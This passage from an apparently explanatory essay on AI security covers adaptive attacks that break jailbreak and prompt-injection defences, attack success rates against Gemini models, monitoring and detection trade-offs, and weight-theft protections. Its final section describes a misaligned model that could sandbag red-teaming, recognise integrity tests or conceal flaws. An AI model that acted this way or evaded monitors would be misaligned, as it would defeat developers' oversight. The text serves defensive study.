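Developers therefore need to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did this for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Many had used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

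Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work, from three automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successes by hand, because automatic graders can be fooled too. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that add instructions to the model's input had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
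- A defence that trains the model on known attacks went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four separate programs that look for suspicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
- One defence relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence, and 95% with it.

On a selection of the tests, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. The percentages show that a defence's good score against old attacks was almost no help in predicting how it would do against new ones. They cannot be used to rank the defences, because each faced different tasks and attacks.

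*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a conventional program to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This agrees with the advice to trust a simple guard over a complicated model, although a program can recognise a known secret much more easily than a harmful email.

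Other new defences also place limits outside the model, for example on which actions an agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that their developers tested them on fixed sets of attacks, as the developers of the earlier defences had. The new defences' good results may hold up better than the earlier ones did, since a limit on actions doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, but that needs testing.

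In the latest study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to make current models take an action unrelated to the user's request. The attacker had up to 320 tries in each of 100 invented situations. The researchers switched off the protections that Google normally places around its Gemini models, so the results apply to the models alone. The last column is calculated from the first, assuming that later tries are no better than earlier ones.

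| Model under attack | Situations in which it resisted 150 tries | Resisted all 320 | Expected for 320 if tries never improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more resistant than its predecessors, and three open-weight models resisted in only 1% of situations. Over 320 tries, Argon resisted somewhat less often than it would have if every try had the same chance of success. This may mean the attacker was learning, but 100 situations provide only weak evidence, and the figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash fit a constant chance.

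The attacker's ability made a larger difference. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Argon resisted 150 tries in every situation. With Argon itself as the attacker, it did so in 87% of situations. A developer who had tested only with the weaker models would have reported a perfect defence. A resistance score therefore needs to be reported with the attacker's name and the number of tries, and it goes out of date when a better attacker appears.

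No test of this kind can prove that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues say that it can at most fail to show that the defence is broken. The 15,000 attacks that produced no leak don't support a 3/n bound on the leak rate, because a single program generated them and they aren't a random sample of future attacks.

### Noticing an attack in time

If a determined attacker will probably get through eventually, the defender can try to detect the failed attempts. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection is even more important than prevention for truly dangerous uses. A user who wants a model's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusal only once, but has to avoid detection with every question. If the model only refuses, the user may look for help elsewhere, but investigators who know about the attempt can stop them.

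The effect can be large. Take the attacker whose every attempt succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, and add a monitor that notices 1% of failed attempts and closes the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the monitor notices is:

3 × 10⁻⁴ / (3 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻²) ≈ 3%

A monitor that misses 99 attempts in 100 has reduced the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 3%, but an attacker who can open 100 accounts is back at 95%. Detection works only if closing an account stops the person behind it, which is why Barak also wants companies to know who their customers are.

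Barak notes that a monitor can flag a request on weaker evidence than a refusal would need, because a false alarm doesn't deprive an honest user of an answer. But someone has to investigate each false alarm. If a service handles a million honest requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, that adds 1,000 cases a day. Monitoring also reduces privacy, and Barak worries that governments could use the same tools to watch their citizens.

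To protect model weights, RAND recommends logs and a funded incident response plan from SL2, and decoys and automatic detection of unusual activity from SL3. The hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building at SL4 also gives defenders time. At one megabit a second, a thief would need 93 days to copy a terabyte, and a large model's weights can take up several terabytes. Some of RAND's experts thought this limit extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would not work and would seriously obstruct legitimate use.

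AI differs most from ordinary computer security in how far a defender can recover from a breach. A bank that loses a password can cancel it, reverse the payments and compensate the customer, so it can tolerate many small breaches and learn from each. A developer can't recall weights that somebody has copied, and nobody can make a person forget how to build a weapon. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. For losses like these, a monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm before the attacker has finished, and quick recovery from minor incidents is little evidence of how the developer would cope with a major one.

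### Whether a jailbreak matters

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take jailbreaks. Those who doubt the danger point to the naive bomb-making advice that jailbroken models give. Barak similarly wrote in early 2025 that the worst a hostile user could get from a chat model was information also available online.

Qi and colleagues reply that a guardrail is a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure in itself, whatever the model then outputs. Security researchers often assess a protection separately from what it currently protects. Someone who finds a flaw in a type of lock doesn't have to show that a particular house contains anything valuable. Kurakin and colleagues similarly had their attacker aim for harmless actions. A model may refuse a harmful action because of the harm, and that would hide that it follows instructions from untrusted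 sources.

Both sides can be right about the same jailbreak because they are answering different questions. To decide how much a jailbreak matters, a developer can ask what depends on the refusal. If the safety case is that a model won't help make a weapon because it refuses, a jailbreak disproves that claim, even if the person who first found it had a harmless purpose. If the case rests on tests showing that the model doesn't know enough to help, the same jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer. The developer has to ask again for each new model, since a more capable one may know enough. Barak also expects the answer to change for agents. They take in material from several parties with conflicting interests, so an attack can hurt someone who did nothing wrong.

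### What a worst-case test can throw away

Security tests can also make a useful safeguard look worthless. Suppose the reactor's agent would send 100 dangerous commands a year by mistake, and a filter stops 99 of them, but a skilled attacker gets past it every time. The worst possible loss is then the same with or without the filter. An engineer who looked only at the worst case might remove it, and 99 more dangerous commands a year would reach the plant.

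Qi and colleagues warn against this and recommend evaluating protection against accidental harm separately from protection against attack. Training models to refuse and filtering their answers reduce accidental harm, although attackers can defeat both. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research on image recognition, in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped a model cope with ordinary distortions. Nasr and colleagues see some value in the detectors they defeated, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. A company can just as easily make the opposite error, by measuring the 99% on ordinary mistakes and advertising it as protection against attack.

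Few studies examine both. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on checking the behaviour of AI agents and similar autonomous systems. They classed 61 as mainly about safety, in a broad sense that includes attacks:

| Subject | Papers | Papers that contribute an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety, such as hazard analysis and safe stopping | 23 | 3 |
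| Adversarial security, such as prompt injection | 29 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 0 |

All but two of the 29 security papers date from 2025 or later. Mirto and colleagues caution that work on one subject does not cover the other, and do not assume that a defence against prompt injection will work properly together with a procedure for stopping safely. At the reactor, somebody would have to test whether the agent still hands control back to the operators while an attacker feeds it false instructions. The counts measure how much researchers have published, not its quality. One reviewer chose the papers, and a second, classifying the same 262, put 69 under safety. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, though the shortage of work on both subjects is clear enough.

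### When the protected system is a suspect

A security team normally knows that the system it protects is not an adversary. The attackers RAND considers are all people or institutions trying to steal the model's weights. A misaligned agent working on its developer's own computers would already have authorized access inside most of the layers of defense.

Some protections against insiders would still work against an AI agent because they don't depend on who is trying to get round them. These include an interface that never releases the full weights, a rule that a second person must approve sensitive actions, and a limit on outgoing data. Other measures that RAND includes, such as security training for staff, vetting, and occasional integrity tests, were designed for people. An agent has no career to lose, and it may pass an integrity test only because it recognises the test.

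The developer may also need help from the model it suspects of being misaligned. Attacks that people devised in a public contest now work on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time, according to Kurakin and colleagues, whereas Argon found a way past its own defences in 34 of 100 situations. The most capable model may therefore be the best available tester. But if it is misaligned, it could hold back, and a long list of failed attacks would then reflect its low effort rather than the strength of the defence. The developer could plant known flaws in the system and check whether the model reports them. This would expose a model that makes little effort, but a deceptive model might report the planted flaws and conceal others. The developer should therefore also use human testers and models from other companies, even if they are less skilled.
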